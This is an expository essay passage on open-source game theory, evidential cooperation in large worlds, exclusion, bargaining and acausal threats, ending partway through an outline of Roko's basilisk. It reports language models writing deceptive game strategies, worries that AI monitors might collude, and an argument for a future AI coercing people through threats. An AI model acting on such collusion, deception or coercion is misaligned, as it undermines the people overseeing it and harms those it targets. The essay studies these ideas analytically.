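The original FairBot can search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer could do. Critch's 2019 journal paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. His FairBot checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that its opponent will cooperate. When *k* is large enough, two such programs cooperate with each other. Their limits and the rest of their code can differ, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

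*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a more trusting program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it doesn't find one. If the limit is ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the proof of defection is longer than that. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to find the proof.

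However, CUPOD defects against itself when its limit is large enough. Let A now be the statement that CUPOD defects against CUPOD. If A has a short enough proof, CUPOD will find it and defect, which makes A true. By the same theorem that leads two FairBots to cooperate, A has a proof, so both copies find it and defect. FairBot cooperates with its copy even though, unlike CUPOD, it defects by default.

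In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot plays CUPOD. Their solution applies to a specific proof system, and they checked it by computer. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. In their system, the swap also turns any proof into another proof of the same length. So if FairBot can prove that CUPOD cooperates, CUPOD can prove that FairBot defects, and vice versa. If both proofs existed, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which would make both proofs wrong. A sound system has no proofs of false statements, so neither program finds a proof. FairBot then defects and gets 5, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

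CUPOD cooperates in this match, but FairBot excludes it because no short enough proof shows that it will. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when the search is limited. If a program cooperates only because its own search failed, a proof that it cooperates has to show that no proof of a certain length exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that this may take more characters than the failed search allowed, and how many more depends on an open problem in logic. PrudentBot faces this difficulty whenever it checks how another proof-searching program treats defectors. Barasz and colleagues said that all their programs had workable limited versions. Critch and colleagues were less sure in 2022, and the result from Duclaux and colleagues gives some support to their caution.

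### Running the other program

A program may be unable to find a proof about its opponent if the opponent is something like a large neural network, whose code is hard to interpret. It could instead run the opponent and copy the opponent's move. But if two programs that do this play each other, neither will ever make a move, because each simulation starts another.

Oesterheld proposed a simple solution in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two copies play each other, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright, which takes 19 simulations on average if the probability is 5 per cent. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 3 each.

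A constant defector meets outright cooperation 5 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the program simulates the defector, sees it defect, and defects too. The defector's expected payoff is

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20,

compared with 3 for cooperating. The small chance of unconditional cooperation gives the defector an extra 0.20. It also reduces the payoff of the player who submitted the program from 1 to 0.95.

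As with joint simulation, the result resembles a repeated game, in which Oesterheld's program effectively plays tit for tat. The chance of another simulation must therefore be at least two thirds to deter occasional defection, so the probability of outright cooperation can't exceed one third. If it were 40 per cent, a constant defector would still get only 2.60, but a program that defected at random 10 per cent of the time would earn about 3.01, slightly more than by always cooperating.

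The programs discussed so far treat their opponents very differently. The table shows how much an opponent gets against each program if the opponent always cooperates, always defects or is a copy of that program. It assumes large search limits for FairBot and CUPOD.

| Program | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 0 | 1 | 3 |
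| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oesterheld's program at 5 per cent | 3 | 1.20 | 3 |

Simulating another program once and copying its simulated action does not always deter it from cheating at random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* with a game of trust. One player has $3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, in which case it doubles to $6. The second player then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Suppose the sender simulates the recipient once and sends the money if the simulated recipient returns $4. A recipient that always returns $4 gets $2, but one that keeps everything a quarter of the time averages $2.25. If the sender runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if the recipient returns $4 in both, the same recipient averages only about $1.69.

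### Several players

With three players, a program may have to simulate two opponents, each of which simulates two more. If each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of stopping, it leads to 1.9 others on average, and the process finishes only about 5 per cent of the time. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this by having each program randomly draw how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already been played. The program then reconstructs those rounds by running all the programs, and controls their random numbers so that each one draws an earlier round. The simulations therefore always end.

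One of their examples shows why a full history can matter. Each of two traders can cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives 8 to that trader alone. A third player can take 3 from one trader and give it to the other. If both traders cooperate and the third player does nothing, everyone gets 6. If one trader defects instead, she gains 5. If the other trader responds by defecting too, the first loses 3 of that gain but is still 2 ahead. She ends up 1 worse off only if the third player also takes 3 from her. Exclusion alone is therefore too weak to sustain cooperation in this game, but exclusion combined with punishment is enough.

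The third player has to take the money from the right trader, though. If it simulates one trader at random and sees her defect, it can't tell whether she defected first or was responding to the other trader's defection. Programs that reconstruct the full history can identify who defected first. With such programs, cooperation by both traders is an equilibrium if the chance of stopping is below one sixth.

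Sanctions that require two punishers to act together are harder to arrange. In another example, three pirates share 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if they all cooperate, but a pirate who steals gets 14. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer alone can't stop a theft. Suppose one pirate's program steals at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs use separate random numbers, so each predicts theft with a probability of at most three quarters, independently of the other. Even at that maximum, both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the thief averages 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating.

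If the programs shared a source of random numbers, their simulations would predict the same thefts, and they would hire lawyers in the same cases. The paper proves that, with such a source, simulation can sustain any outcome in which every player gets more than her guaranteed minimum. Without one, its programs can roughly sustain the outcomes from which no player can gain by deviating some fraction of the time, if each other player independently notices with a probability equal to that fraction. No program that relies purely on simulation can make all three pirates cooperate without a shared source. Distant agents would have no obvious shared source of randomness, so they could struggle to coordinate a punishment that one of them cannot carry out alone.

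### Sanctions in proportion to the offence

CliqueBot and FairBot refuse all cooperation with a program that fails their test. A graded sanction instead takes an amount from the offender that depends on the damage. Suppose Alice and Bob can each put $100 into a machine that pays the other person $200. If both do, each gains $100. If only Alice does, she loses $100 and Bob gains $200. They then divide another $1,000. A coin toss decides who proposes the split, and if the other person rejects it, neither gets any of the $1,000.

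Alice puts in her $100. If Bob does the same, she insists on an equal split of the $1,000. If he doesn't, she insists on $700, because his defection has cost her $200. Bob ends up with $100 + $500 = $600 if he cooperates and $200 + $300 = $500 if he defects. Alice gets $600 in both cases. The sanction deters Bob and fully compensates Alice, but it still leaves Bob enough to make the split worth accepting.

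If the coin makes Bob the proposer, Alice can enforce her terms by sometimes rejecting his offer. Suppose he has defected and offers her only half. He would keep $500, so if she accepts slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, he can expect slightly less than $300. He does better to offer her the $700, which leaves him $300. Bob has a reason to cooperate only if the pot is more than $200, because he gains $100 by defecting and Alice can't withhold more than his half.

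Programs that can read each other's code can deter defection even if the division doesn't come after the game at the machines. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice's and Bob's programs play at the machines, with no access to each other's code, or divide the $1,000, with full access. If they divide the money, Alice's program can work out whether Bob's would have defected at the machines and, if so, insist on an extra $200, even though no defection took place. Bob can expect $300 from a program that would cooperate at the machines and $250 from one that would defect, so the sanction deters defection.

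If the programs play at the machines with probability *p*, Alice needs an extra 200*p*/(1 − *p*) dollars in the division to make up for her expected loss. When *p* is above 5/7, this is more than Bob's entire $500 share, so she cannot get full compensation. When *p* is above 5/6, even losing his whole share would not deter Bob.

### Programs by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied language models that wrote programs to play these games, in pairs and in evolving populations, and revised the programs over repeated games. They also tested how well models could predict and classify the strategies in such programs. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, some maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive. The deceptive strategies suggest that an agent can have access to a program's code without understanding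 what the program will do.

Language models have also helped with the proofs, writing most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code that Duclaux and colleagues used to verify how their programs play against each other. Critch and colleagues' programs look for proofs by trying every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, which would be hopeless in practice. Duclaux and colleagues' newer work suggests that an automated system could find some of these proofs more sensibly, although the models had about two months and human researchers designed the definitions and statements.

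### What the players have to know

Duclaux and colleagues also examined what happens when programs know less about each other, using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chose among eight fixed programs, including FairBot. When the programs had full access to each other's code, both players used FairBot at least one time in nine in every equilibrium where they always cooperated. This fits FairBot's role as an enforcer, since defectors could exploit a population of unconditional cooperators.

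The researchers then gave each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. A program cooperated if enough of the probability fell on programs it would have cooperated with. Except in a few narrow ranges at low transparency, more information increased both the highest level of cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the level that emerged when successful programs spread. The researchers worry that AI systems assigned to check on one another might collude, so they see this result as a reason to control what such systems know.

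They also prove a more general limit. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. This can happen, for example, when the opponent only tests the program on a fixed set of inputs, since those tests don't constrain how it behaves on others. The opponent's response then can't depend on what the program does, so the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

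Distant agents can only infer each other's programs, and if their inferences can't distinguish a conditional cooperator from a defector that resembles it, the threat in FairBot's code has no effect. Handing over the code also creates a causal link that gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to submit FairBot when her opponent has done so, and distant agents lack that link. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet." They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of code as the most artificial part of the setup.

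Even with this exchange, the ability to punish doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing hers alone. Under the folk theorem, one player can also exploit the other in equilibrium. Suppose Alice's program cooperates and Bob's cooperates half the time, but each defects if the other's text differs at all from a specified text. Alice gets 1.50 on average and Bob gets 4. Alice would get at most 1 if she submitted another program, so she has no reason to switch.

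Programs can also punish behaviour other than a refusal to cooperate with them. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. TrollBot defects against FairBot and PrudentBot because both would refuse to cooperate with such a program.

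## Exclusion when cooperation rests on similar reasoning

FairBot can exclude defectors because it can read their code. Agents in distant parts of the universe can't read each other's code and may know very little about each other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies only on the likelihood that agents who reason alike will choose alike. This makes cooperation at a distance easier but changes what exclusion can achieve.

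### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld proposed ECL in 2017 under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone on Earth can observe, and if so it probably contains a vast number of intelligent agents. Some of them will think about cooperation much as a given person does but want different things.

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with broader values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art has nearly run out of ways to make her own world more interesting, but that world is full of misery she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is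 evidence that the second will help too.

An agent's choice may be only weak evidence about what any one distant agent will choose. Proponents reply that there are enough agents for weak evidence to add up. If helping raises the chance that each of a billion agents helps by 0.1 percentage points, she can expect a million more helpers. But some of these agents share her values, and when they help others they do less for those values. Treutlein weighs the two effects by how common she believes each kind of agent to be. Suppose that compromise makes each agent with her values produce 2 fewer units of what she values, and each agent with other values produce 5 more. She then gains only if fewer than 5/7 of the agents share her values. If almost all of them do, she loses nothing by being excluded.

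Unlike partners in acausal trade, Oesterheld's agents don't need to make their help conditional on a prediction, because their similarity already connects their choices. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*, a trader usually wants to verify that her partner is cooperating, whereas a participant in ECL does not. ECL remains a minority interest, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research took place, does not currently count it among its research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

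### Help without repayment

Traders normally help people who can help them in return. To show that similar reasoners can cooperate without this, Oesterheld describes six people in a circle, each of whom can give the next person $5 or keep $2. If they play repeatedly, tit for tat could sustain giving, but four other players would have to pass on a defection before it reached the person who can reward the defector, and any of them might fail to do so. The length of the chain doesn't matter for similar reasoners, because each player only has to ask whether her choice is evidence of what the person before her chooses.

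In the donation ladder, Oesterheld replaces the circle with a long list. Each player can again give her successor $5 or keep $2, but the first player has no predecessor and the last has no successor. No player can ever repay her benefactor, however often they play, so causal cooperation can't arise. If the players don't know their positions, each probably has a predecessor who is deciding in the same way. A player who gives will therefore probably receive $5, while one who keeps will probably end up with only the $2. The costs and benefits are the same as in the earlier detection example, so giving pays if it is evidence that raises the probability of the predecessor's gift by slightly more than 0.4. In a list of 100, players receive $4.95 on average if they all give, compared with $2 if they all keep.

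Cooperation unravels if the players know their positions. Player 1 has no predecessor, so her giving would not be evidence that anyone gives to her, and she keeps her $2. Player 2 can work this out, so she expects nothing from player 1 whatever she does and keeps her money too. Player 3 foresees player 2's decision, and so on down the list. This resembles the argument that a known last round destroys cooperation in the repeated game, except that it starts with the first player instead of the last round. Everyone ends up with $2, although 99 of the 100 players would have had $5 if all had given.

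An updateless policy prevents this if the players adopt it before learning their positions, or reason as if they had. Player 1 then gives up her $2 because the policy would have brought her $5 almost anywhere else on the list. Oesterheld also suggests that players far down the list might do better not to think about player 1. Player 42 could reason that her neighbours are in nearly the same position and will choose as she does, although player 1 can hardly overlook that she is first.

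Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilisation that discovers a primitive one and could seize its resources. The primitive civilisation can't retaliate or offer anything worth having. But the powerful civilisation doesn't know how it compares with all the others, and the way it treats the weak is evidence of how stronger civilisations would treat it. If every civilisation advertised its strength, the strongest would know it was player 1 and would lose this reason for restraint. Hiding one's strength might therefore help preserve cooperation.

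Values can create the same one-sidedness. Oesterheld's character Luca believes that ordinary computation can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in universes that consist of computation. Their inhabitants can do nothing for him, but they may care about his universe, and he knows some ways to please them that require little of him. Oesterheld thinks that Luca should please them, because doing so makes it more likely that agents whom Luca can't help will help him.

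### Whom cooperators can leave out

Cooperators therefore have no reason to exclude agents just because they can't repay. Oesterheld allows cooperators to exclude only agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all. Every superrational cooperator knows that "this exclusion will not affect her", and that holds even if similar agents adopt the same restriction. The restriction just saves her the effort of helping agents whose choices are unconnected with hers.

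Oesterheld considers any stricter rule risky. If a cooperator also excludes weak agents, or agents whose values are troublesome to serve, her decision is evidence that similar agents are choosing exclusions that suit them, and some of those may apply to her. For example, most agents probably value what happens in each place separately, so others can serve them without much coordination. An agent who cares about average well-being across the whole universe is harder to serve. The majority could save themselves trouble by ignoring such an agent, but Oesterheld warns that this makes it more likely that others will exclude them in other ways.

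Parts of this argument go back to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Oesterheld cites pages 287 to 292 of the book on cooperation without any causal path back, the danger of excluding too many agents, and the greater value of helping those with whom one is more strongly correlated. Drescher calls the mechanism subjunctive reciprocity and uses it to justify apparently altruistic behaviour. According to Oesterheld, the main difference is that Drescher considers agents on Earth. Oesterheld thinks the argument is weak there because people usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. Distant agents lack that evidence, so their own choices matter more as evidence about each other.

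Correlation comes in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary around whom an agent may exclude. Two AI systems that use the same decision theory may be more closely correlated than two people, and the closer the correlation, the smaller the recipient's gain needs to be for helping to be worthwhile. Oesterheld leaves open whether cooperators would divide into clusters of agents that reason alike, perhaps with similar values.

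Read literally, the rule is also more about why agents cooperate than whether they do. A causal decision theorist who helps everyone out of kindness doesn't cooperate superrationally, and her kindness gives others no evidence that anyone would respond to theirs. Others could therefore leave her out, much as PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators.

Agents who don't take part may nevertheless benefit if distant cooperators share their values. Oesterheld illustrates this with two people on Earth in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each of them 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, with 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. The first takes part in ECL and the second does not, but some distant cooperators hold the second player's values. The first player therefore counts his payoff as well as her own:

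| Second player's move | Her total if she cooperates | Her total if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 4 | 3 |
| Defects | 3 | 2 |

She does better by cooperating either way, so he can defect and collect 3. She would still prefer him to cooperate, and Oesterheld notes that she might punish him to some extent if they played repeatedly, but that would be ordinary causal enforcement. Cooperators at a distance can't withhold help from his values without also withholding it from each other.

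### Correlation and sanction

Oesterheld doesn't examine whether his exclusion rule could enforce cooperation, but his account suggests that it mostly could not. Players 41 and 42 on the ladder, for example, don't know their positions. If player 42 keeps her $2, this is evidence that player 41 kept his, so she probably doesn't get the $5. Player 41 isn't punishing her defection, because he has no policy of responding to her. If a committed defector replaced her, he would behave exactly as before, whereas FairBot would switch from cooperating to defecting if its opponent changed in this way.

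The exclusion rule is conditional, because an agent who stops reasoning superrationally loses help that she would otherwise have received. But the prospect of exclusion gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change, and an evidential decision theorist whose choices are closely correlated with other agents' choices has a reason to cooperate even if nobody ever excludes anyone. The rule therefore seems to apply mainly to agents it can't influence. Cooperators save resources by following it but deter hardly anybody.

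They would also gain little from policing each other. In ordinary cooperation, agents reward and punish what they can observe, so someone who can convincingly pretend to cooperate may have no reason to do more. Oesterheld argues that pretence has no value in ECL. An agent who talks at length about cooperation but makes only a token effort has evidence that similar agents are doing the same. If she spends her time working out how others might cheat her, she has evidence that they are wasting their time the same way. Even though nobody will check, her best policy is to sincerely try to benefit values other than her own.

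Lukas Gloor observes in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018) that letting agents see whether others are reciprocating may even break the correlation between their decisions. He recommends cooperating with people on Earth who hold different values, but he does not think correlation with those people is what keeps anyone honest. Someone who cheats a neighbour gains locally but loses whatever evidence her cooperation gave that agents elsewhere cooperate too. That loss deters her only if she believes in ECL. Gloor acknowledges that someone who is sure ECL will never work may have an incentive to fake enthusiasm for it.

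### Agents who might still respond

Exclusion might influence agents who accept acausal reasons but whose correlation with others is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a player's predecessor on the ladder is 65 per cent likely to give if she gives and 35 per cent likely if she doesn't. The difference is 0.3, which is below the 0.4 she needs, so she keeps her $2.

Now suppose that a predecessor who is willing to give also predicts her choice, and withholds the $5 if he expects her to keep her money. If his predictions are right 80 per cent of the time, whichever she chooses, she receives the $5 with probability 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 if she gives and 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07 if she doesn't. The difference is now 0.45, so she gives. Exclusion does enforce cooperation here, but only because he can predict her individual choice with more than 75 per cent accuracy. ECL was supposed to make such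 predictions unnecessary. Like accurate simulation, these predictions may also remove the predictor's own reason for giving.

The prospect of exclusion by distant cooperators gives a causal decision theorist no reason to change how she makes decisions, even if she is still able to. As Oesterheld's example of overnight copying illustrated, she has reason to change only to influence the copies and predictions that others will make from her future self. The reasoning of distant agents doesn't depend on her future self.

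Oesterheld mentions a partial exception that depends on the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe continually divides into branches. A commitment an agent makes now would also bind her successors in branches that have yet to separate, so she could have a causal reason to arrange cooperation among them. This reason would not extend to civilisations that developed independently of hers.

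Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct is harder to classify. Suppose she gives evidential decision theory a 10 per cent chance of being right and weighs each theory's recommendation by its probability and by how much is at stake. Cooperating means a certain loss of 2. If correlation alone makes cooperating worth 15 to her under evidential decision theory, the expected benefit is 1.5 and she refuses. If exclusion of non-cooperators raised that value to 30, the expected benefit would be 3 and she would cooperate, so the threat would have influenced her even though she thinks it very probably irrelevant.

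How often this could happen depends on how large the stakes are. Gloor argues that the number of participants alone doesn't support a strong wager on ECL, even though ECL would connect each choice with so many others. He reasons that other agents give one's own values only a share of their attention, and that this share shrinks as more kinds of agent join. He attributes the gains to shared priorities and to differences in what each agent does well.

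### What an excluded agent falls back on

Exclusion may still affect the terms of cooperation, even if it can't make anyone cooperate. Treutlein observes that agents in separate universes have "no way to enforce an agreement", but still models ECL as a bargaining problem. The agents need to arrive independently at the same compromise without negotiating, and a well-justified bargaining rule might give them an obvious one to choose.

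One such rule, the Nash bargaining solution, defines each agent's fallback as what she would get without an agreement. It then picks the outcome that maximizes the product of all the agents' gains over their fallbacks. An agent with a better fallback can generally expect better terms. The simplest fallback is what each agent would get if everyone pursued only her own values.

Treutlein shows that this rule can give some agents a reason to leave others out. In his first example, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 for themselves, 2.5 for each member of the pair, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 for herself or 0.5 for each of the others.

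| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pursues her own values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution for all three | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Player 3 receives the most under the full compromise and contributes nothing, because her help is worth so little to the others. Players 1 and 2 exclude her, even though she hasn't defected, because each of them gains by doing so. She can't change this, because she would lose more than she gained from any offer that made including her worthwhile to them.

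This seems to conflict with Oesterheld's warning against excluding agents who can't reciprocate. The difference may lie in what the players know. A player who was equally likely to be in any of the three positions would get 4.78 on average from the full compromise and 4.33 from the pair's arrangement, so she would prefer the inclusive rule until she learned that she was player 1 or 2. Similarly, player 1 on the donation ladder stops giving once she knows that she is first.

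An excluded agent may also end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In Treutlein's second example, players 1 and 2 each have a private goal that also benefits player 3, and they share a goal that doesn't benefit her. If all three act separately, they get 5, 5 and 15. If players 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal, they get 8 each and player 3 gets 5. A compromise worth 6, 6 and 17 would be better for everyone than acting separately, but players 1 and 2 would prefer 8 each. Treutlein proves that in this game, whenever a compromise gives every player at least what she would get by acting separately, some group can do better by leaving, so no such compromise is stable.

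Player 3 loses 10 compared with her baseline as a side effect of cooperation between the others, although nobody is punishing her. A distant agent who found herself worse off could not infer from that alone that someone had meant to harm her.

Treutlein proves that stable outcomes exist without threats as long as each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents. He also suggests a less generous fallback, which is the most an agent could get alone if the others settled on the efficient arrangement worst for her. In the second example, player 3's fallback drops from 15 to 5. The Nash rule would then give the three players 7, 7 and 11, instead of the 6, 6 and 17 it gives when they start from their separate payoffs. The prospect of exclusion thus lowers player 3's payoff by 6 even though she stays in the agreement. Treutlein presents the new fallback as a way to guarantee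 stability, but it doesn't seem to do so with the Nash rule, because players 1 and 2 could still leave and get 8 each.

The fallback matters even more if agents can choose it to improve their position. Treutlein considers a two-player game in which each player gets 3 without an agreement. With that as the fallback, the Nash rule gives each of them 4. The second player also has a harmful option that would leave her with 2 and the first player with −3. If that becomes the fallback, the Nash rule gives the second player 4.75 and the first player 2.5, which is less than the 3 the first player would get without an agreement.

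Treutlein doubts that such fallbacks belong in ECL, since its participants make no explicit threats and a rational agent should arguably refuse coerced terms. But his formal results don't exclude them. He uses dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is best given what it implies about the others' acts. The coerced compromise satisfies this condition, and so does every outcome that is better for all the players than acting separately. Similar reasoning is therefore compatible with a wide range of terms.

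### Narrower rules and unlike agents

Gloor favours serving fewer agents' values than Oesterheld does, because working out what other agents want takes effort. An agent with unlimited computing power would do best to include everyone who takes part, but a human has to study each set of values before serving it, and the effort grows with the number of sets. Gloor suggests serving mainly the values that people on Earth hold, because we understand those best. If civilisations with completely alien values follow the same rule, they will look after the values they know. He doesn't present this as settled, and CLR published his post with a note that it was half-baked and unpolished.

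Gloor's rule excludes far more agents than Oesterheld's, but it doesn't obviously favour whoever adopts it. He is more worried about rules that covertly favour their adopters. He imagines one group whose priorities most other participants share and another whose priorities are rare and complicated. The first group may be tempted to decide that a crude rule is good enough, such as doing whatever benefits many values, because it suits them. The second group has no such temptation, so the first group can't treat its own choice as evidence that the second will adopt the crude rule too. Gloor calls the mistake of treating it as evidence superrationalizing. This mistake reduces the gains that the first group can expect, even though nobody has detected the bias or decided to penalise it.

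A more basic objection is that, unlike two players of a prisoner's dilemma, a human and a distant civilisation have different options, and neither has one labelled "cooperate". Finnveden replies in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023) that agents can decide at a more abstract level. A person can resolve to be more willing to help other value systems held by agents with whom she is plausibly correlated, or to avoid doing those value systems great harm. The corresponding resolution for someone in a different situation is fairly clear, and all sides can gain if they keep to it. An abstract resolution is harder to police than a move in a game, since two agents may keep the same resolution by doing different things.

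It can also be unclear whom to include when evidence runs in only one direction, for instance because some agents know more than others. Suppose Ann's choice is evidence about Ben's, Ben's is evidence about Cara's, and Cara's is evidence about Ann's, but not the reverse. If everyone helps the person their own choice is evidence about, Cara helps Ann, but Ann's choice tells her nothing about Cara's. If everyone instead helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Ann helps Cara and Ben helps Ann. Ann's decision to follow this second rule is evidence that Ben follows it too, so she has a reason to adopt it. On this reasoning, Ann can leave Ben out even though she hopes for his help.

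A distant superintelligence might know so much about humans that its own choice gave it no further evidence about theirs. It would then be in the position of player 1 on the ladder. Unless it followed an updateless policy, it would have no reason to include humans in trade, however much they cooperated.

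## Threats of harm by an agent that predicts its target

A superintelligence with no reason to include humans in trade might still want something from them, and it could threaten harm to get it. Such a threat affects the target's incentives differently from exclusion. But when two agents have never met, it can be hard to say whether one is threatening the other or excluding it from trade.

### Refusing help and threatening harm

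A mechanic who won't repair a car unless the owner pays $1,000 is making an offer, and a gangster who will blow it up unless she pays $1,000 is making a threat. Both make the state of her car depend on whether she pays. The two differ in what would have happened to the car if neither had approached her.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes blackmail from trade by comparing the target's options with the default, which is what would have happened without the demand. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. A trader offers her something better than the default. Without a default for comparison, not blowing up her car would look like a gift. The post also raises a puzzle about this definition. Once somebody has made the demand, the default can no longer happen,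 so it is unclear why it should affect what the target does next.

Philosophers have argued about such defaults since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* credits the essay with starting a line of theories that compare the target's situation to a baseline. In Nozick's account, a threat makes the consequences of an action worse than they would be in the normal course of events.

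Nozick did not always use that baseline. As *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* explains, he sometimes compared a proposal with what morality requires. Suppose a slave-owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip a beating in return for some task. This improves on a normal morning, but Nozick counted it as a threat because the owner ought not to beat the slave at all. In another case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality presumably requires the dealer not to sell drugs, but Nozick took the usual sale as the baseline and again found a threat. Both times he chose the baseline that the recipient would prefer.

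Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as a baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with a "subtraction baseline", which is what remains when the proposer's contribution is removed.

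Agents who have never dealt with each other have no normal course of events between them, and they can't ask each other what morality requires. Subtraction needs no shared history, but it can give a different answer from the other baselines. In Treutlein's second example, player 3 gets 15 when everyone acts separately, including 10 from things players 1 and 2 do for their own reasons. Suppose they threatened to stop unless she helped them. Compared with the 15 she would otherwise have had, this is a threat of harm, but if she subtracts their contribution, her baseline is 5 and they are only threatening to withhold a benefit.

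Commenters on the LessWrong post suggested other tests that don't require a shared history. One was to ask what the other party would have done if he had not expected the target to respond to incentives. Someone who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child is a blackmailer if he would otherwise have done it for nothing, but is offering a trade if he would otherwise have walked past. The commenter who proposed this test noticed that agents could gain by making themselves callous, so that their threats would pass as offers. Another commenter pointed out that people want traders to choose them but want threateners to choose somebody else.

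This last test is probably the most useful between distant agents, because to apply it the target needs only her own preferences and her estimate of what the other agent would do. It doesn't settle cases like that of player 3, who would be glad that players 1 and 2 existed but sorry that they had thought of making demands. But it does identify the clear cases, in which an agent spends resources on harming the target, which it would not have done if it had never considered her.

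### The target's threshold

Suppose a punisher wants something from a target. Complying costs the target 4 and gives the punisher 10. Punishment costs the target 20 and the punisher 2. The table shows their payoffs relative to a baseline with no demand, with the target's first:

| Target's choice | No punishment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −4, 10 | −24, 8 |
| Refuse | 0, 0 | −20, −2 |

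The punisher can't observe the target and has to predict her choice. Let *a* be the probability that its prediction is right, whichever choice she makes, and let *e* be the probability that it carries out the punishment after predicting refusal. It never punishes after predicting compliance. If the target counts non-causal dependence, she expects −4 − 20*e*(1 − *a*) from complying and −20*ea* from refusing. Complying is better when

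*e*(2*a* − 1) > 4/20 = 0.2.

If the punisher always punishes when it predicts refusal, its predictions must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to give the target a reason to comply. If it follows through only half the time, they must be right more than 70 per cent of the time, and if it follows through a quarter of the time, more than 90 per cent. If it follows through 20 per cent of the time or less, even perfect prediction gives the target no reason to comply. How reliably a punisher carries out its threats therefore matters as much as how well it predicts.

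This is the same threshold as for exclusion, with the harm of punishment in place of the value of help, but the target is much worse off. In the earlier example of exclusion, an agent who gave up 2 for help worth 5 gained 3 overall. Here the target loses 4 by complying, even if the punisher never makes a mistake. If the punisher is right only 70 per cent of the time and always carries out its threat, she expects to lose 10 by complying and 14 by refusing, so she complies, though she would be much better off if the punisher had never considered her.

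A punisher can also make up for poor accuracy by threatening a worse punishment. An agent excluded from trade can lose no more than the help was worth, but harm has no such limit. If the target thinks that refusing raises her chance of punishment by only 1 percentage point, a punishment that makes her worse off by more than 400 is still enough. This is one reason stories about acausal threats tend to involve torture.

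As with exclusion, none of this gives a causal decision theorist a reason to comply if she can't affect the prediction.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of such a threat comes from a LessWrong user called Roko, who posted it on 23 July 2010. He was writing for people who worried about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and who felt that they should give as much money as possible to reduce them. His argument went roughly as follows:

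1. People might build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This was a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, for an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress.
2. Such an AI could prevent a vast amount of suffering and death, so it would want people to have created it as early as possible.
3. It might use a decision theory that counts non-causal dependence, such as Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT). It could then regard its policy on punishment as affecting the choices of earlier people who had predicted that policy.
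4. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income. People who had thought about this possibility would be especially likely targets, because they were better placed to predict what the AI would do.
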